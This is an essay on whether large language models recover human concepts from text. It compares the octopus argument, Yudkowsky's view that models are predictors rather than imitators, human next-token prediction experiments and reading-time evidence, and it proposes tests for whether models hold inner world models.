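Similarly, one sentence about bananas may not mention their colour, while many sentences about ripening, peel and lemons could together imply it. This is only an analogy, since text is not a simple physical system, but it shows that we can't easily tell by intuition what a learner could recover from text.

Piantadosi and Hill write that models have matched human data more closely as they have improved, and they expect this to continue. The trends in typical colours, acceptability ratings and average judgments in psychology experiments mostly support their view. The trend in sentence completions does too, at least for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest that Jacobs and Grobol tested. The brain-scan evidence is less convincing than it was in 2022, because larger untrained models also tend to fit the scans better.

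Reading times are the main exception. Defenders of the account could reply that the time someone spends on a word reveals little about their concepts. That is reasonable, but they would need to say in advance which human measures do reveal concepts, because otherwise they could dismiss any unfavourable trend the same way.

Some other replies to the octopus argument don't depend on model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the view that a word can refer to something because of its history in a community. People can talk about the mathematician Peano without having met him, and a model trained on the community's text may inherit this ability. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that even n-gram models produce meaningful text. If so, "banana" can be meaningful whether it comes from a table of word counts or from the largest model, and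 trends with size can't settle whether models' words have meaning.

*Language Models Model Language* (2025) defends the linguist Mańczak's view that language is the totality of texts, organised by frequency. On this view, a model that matches the text has learned the language, and its factual errors show only that it doesn't model anything besides language. But people find "The ocelot slept" as acceptable as "The cat slept", though "ocelot" is a much rarer word, so frequency alone doesn't explain their judgments of sentences.

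### Predicting people without being like them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. One of his examples is a list that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. A person can choose 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8,633, 89, 97". A model that processes text from left to right is given 8,633 first and has to factorise it to predict the numbers that follow. With much larger primes, the writer's task is still easy but the model's is far harder. Another example is the results section of a scientific paper, since the scientists only had to report what happened, while a model has to predict it.

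The same distinction applies to mistakes. Yudkowsky compares a model to an actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce their errors on stage without being prone to them herself. He concludes that it would be surprising if models trained on such a different and harder task ended up thinking as people do.

Readers objected that a fact about the training task doesn't show what kind of system the training produces. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that, at some level of description, people also predict what they will sense next. Calling a model a predictor therefore doesn't show that it differs from a person.

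In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading, that the task doesn't guarantee that a model will stop at human ability. This reading is much easier to defend, and it implies that larger models should overtake people at predicting text and keep improving, but not that they must do so by nonhuman means.

### How well people predict the next word

Even small language models have beaten people at predicting the next token. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess passages from the web one token at a time, showing them the right answer after each guess. The players were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and a GPT-Neo model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses,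 which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

The game was somewhat unfair to people, who aren't used to text split into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether it shrank because whole words are easier for people or because the filter removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

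A single best guess also reveals little about a person's other expectations. In a second experiment, 54 people saw the start of a passage with two possible next tokens, and judged how likely each was to be the real one. Comparisons like these can be turned into a probability. Write h(y) for the probability that a person gives to the real token, y:

```
1 / h(y)  =  Σ h(x) / h(y),   summed over every token x in the vocabulary
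```

Suppose the only possible tokens are "mat", "floor" and "roof", and a player thinks "floor" is three times as likely as "mat" and "roof" is as likely as "mat". Relative to "mat", the likelihoods add up to 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, so the player gives "mat" a probability of 1/5. A real vocabulary would require about 50,000 comparisons per token, so the researchers asked about a small sample of likely tokens and weighted the answers to compensate.

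People again did worse than a small model, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. This result is less reliable than the first because it covers only 120 tokens and people find it hard to express their expectations as accurate probabilities. Some players also found the scoring confusing.

People still wrote more coherent text than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all of them. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models' advantage in prediction may come from storing more general knowledge than people do, and that a good next-token predictor may still be bad at planning.

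Nearly all the models in the size comparisons had at least 100 million parameters, so judging by these scores, many of them were probably already better than people at next-token prediction. Yet the larger models matched people's completions, acceptability ratings and colour judgments more closely. Surpassing people at prediction therefore doesn't make a model less human-like in every respect.

### Knowing and remembering too much

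Scale may make language models less like people when they are used to predict reading times. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that models predict reading times worse as they improve because they have more knowledge and better memory than readers. A child has encountered at most about 100 million English words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 models trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. A model that has learned where Elvis Presley was born gives "Tupelo" a high probability after "Elvis Presley was born in", while a reader who doesn't know may half-expect any of several cities.

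Models also have nearly perfect access to earlier words in a text. When a passage is repeated, they give the repeated words probabilities close to one, while people predict those words much less well.

Training language models further on a moderate amount of text from fields such as biology and physics improved their predictions of how experts in those fields read. Too much of this text made the predictions worse, as one would expect if the models had gained more knowledge than the experts have.

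The evidence about memory for earlier words is more mixed. In several studies, models fitted reading times better when they had limited access to earlier words. But Oh and Linzen also cite a study in which giving models a fading memory made the fit worse, and Kajikawa and colleagues found that long contexts can improve the fit.

A large model also computes more than its final predictions. Its earlier layers usually fit reading times better than the last one does, so Kuribayashi and colleagues describe more human-like models as "nested" inside large ones.

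### Which results separate the accounts

The table compares some of the main results with what each view predicts. The second column uses Liu and colleagues' version of the octopus argument, in which models inherit the gaps and distortions in text.

| Result | Models inherit the text's gaps | Models recover people's concepts | Models are predictors, not imitators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models name typical colours more accurately | Not expected | Expected | Expected |
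| Larger models usually predict reading times worse | No clear prediction | Not expected | Expected |
| In several older families, larger models repeat more misconceptions | Expected | No clear prediction | Expected |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates of people's answers are closer to the truth than its own answers are to people's | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Expected |

The colour results don't show whether models are recovering people's concepts or just predicting well, because people's answers are mostly right. When a model repeats misconceptions, we also can't tell whether it has inherited flaws or is predicting skilfully, since a model that predicts what people write should sometimes predict their false beliefs. All three views can explain why a model doesn't learn which animal is on the left from captions that never mention position.

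The predictor view fits the results in this table best, partly because it rules out so little. Under this view, a human error can count as a good prediction and a correct answer as superhuman ability. The Gemini result is the closest match to Yudkowsky's actress, because the model can estimate how people answer without answering that way itself. But Gemini's training went well beyond text prediction, and that additional training may be why its own answers differ from its estimates.

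Base models would provide a better test. Researchers could give them the problem about the bats in the cave either as an ordinary person's hurried quiz answers or as a teacher's worked solution. A good predictor should give the tempting answer, 30 days, in the quiz and the correct answer, 59 days, in the worked solution. If this difference grew with model size, that would be evidence that larger models were learning to predict people's errors without becoming more prone to them. If larger models gave the tempting answer more often in both, that would be evidence against the actress comparison.

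### From human answers to human knowledge

A large model could say that most bananas are yellow for any of three reasons. It may have learned how writers use "most", or a longer phrase that usually ends in "yellow". It may have stored someone's explicit statement about the colour of bananas. Or it may have an inner model of the world that relates bananas, ripeness and colours in roughly the right way.

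*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes this objection more generally. Very different systems can produce the same outputs, so human-like output is only one part of the evidence that a model has a human ability. The paper proposes building systems that clearly lack the ability and checking whether they can get the same scores. For example, a lookup table of 521 objects and their colours would do very well on the colour test.

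A lookup table would fail on questions it didn't contain, so new questions can help rule it out. Liu and colleagues note that a model could match objects with colours without knowing how the colours relate. They suggest asking whether it knows that scarlet is a kind of red. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues in which a model trained on text recovered key parts of the geometry of colour space. This is better evidence of an inner model of colour than a correct answer about the colour of bananas, but it doesn't show that the language model uses that structure when it answers.

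A direct test would be to change the model's internal representation of a banana's colour and then ask other questions that depend on it, such as whether a banana would be easy to see on a yellow cloth. If the model changed only its answer about what colour a banana is, it probably stores that answer separately. If its related answers changed to match, that would be much stronger evidence of an inner model.

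Wrong answers are ambiguous too, because a model may fail for reasons other than a lack of ability. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence (what a system can do) and performance (what it does on a given occasion). A model may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Similarly, the errors that the largest PaLM model made about colour when given no worked examples did not show that it lacked the knowledge.

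Success on one human measure is also a poor predictor of success on another. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) followed the language model OLMo 2 through training. The model scored above 80% on a wide range of grammar tests within 25 billion tokens. It needed at least 300 billion to do reliably better than chance on false-belief tasks, which ask, for instance, where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. Its performance on these tasks was erratic, and on questions where the person's belief was false, it got worse as training went on.

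Knowledge that people get from their senses may be even harder to learn from text. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) cites evidence that models without sensory input poorly represent what things feel like and how people handle them, but it also notes contrary findings. Researchers have not agreed on which kinds of meaning a model could learn from text, even in principle. Oh and Linzen point out that most people probably learned that bananas are yellow by looking at them, so a text-only model that correctly gives their color must have learned it another way.
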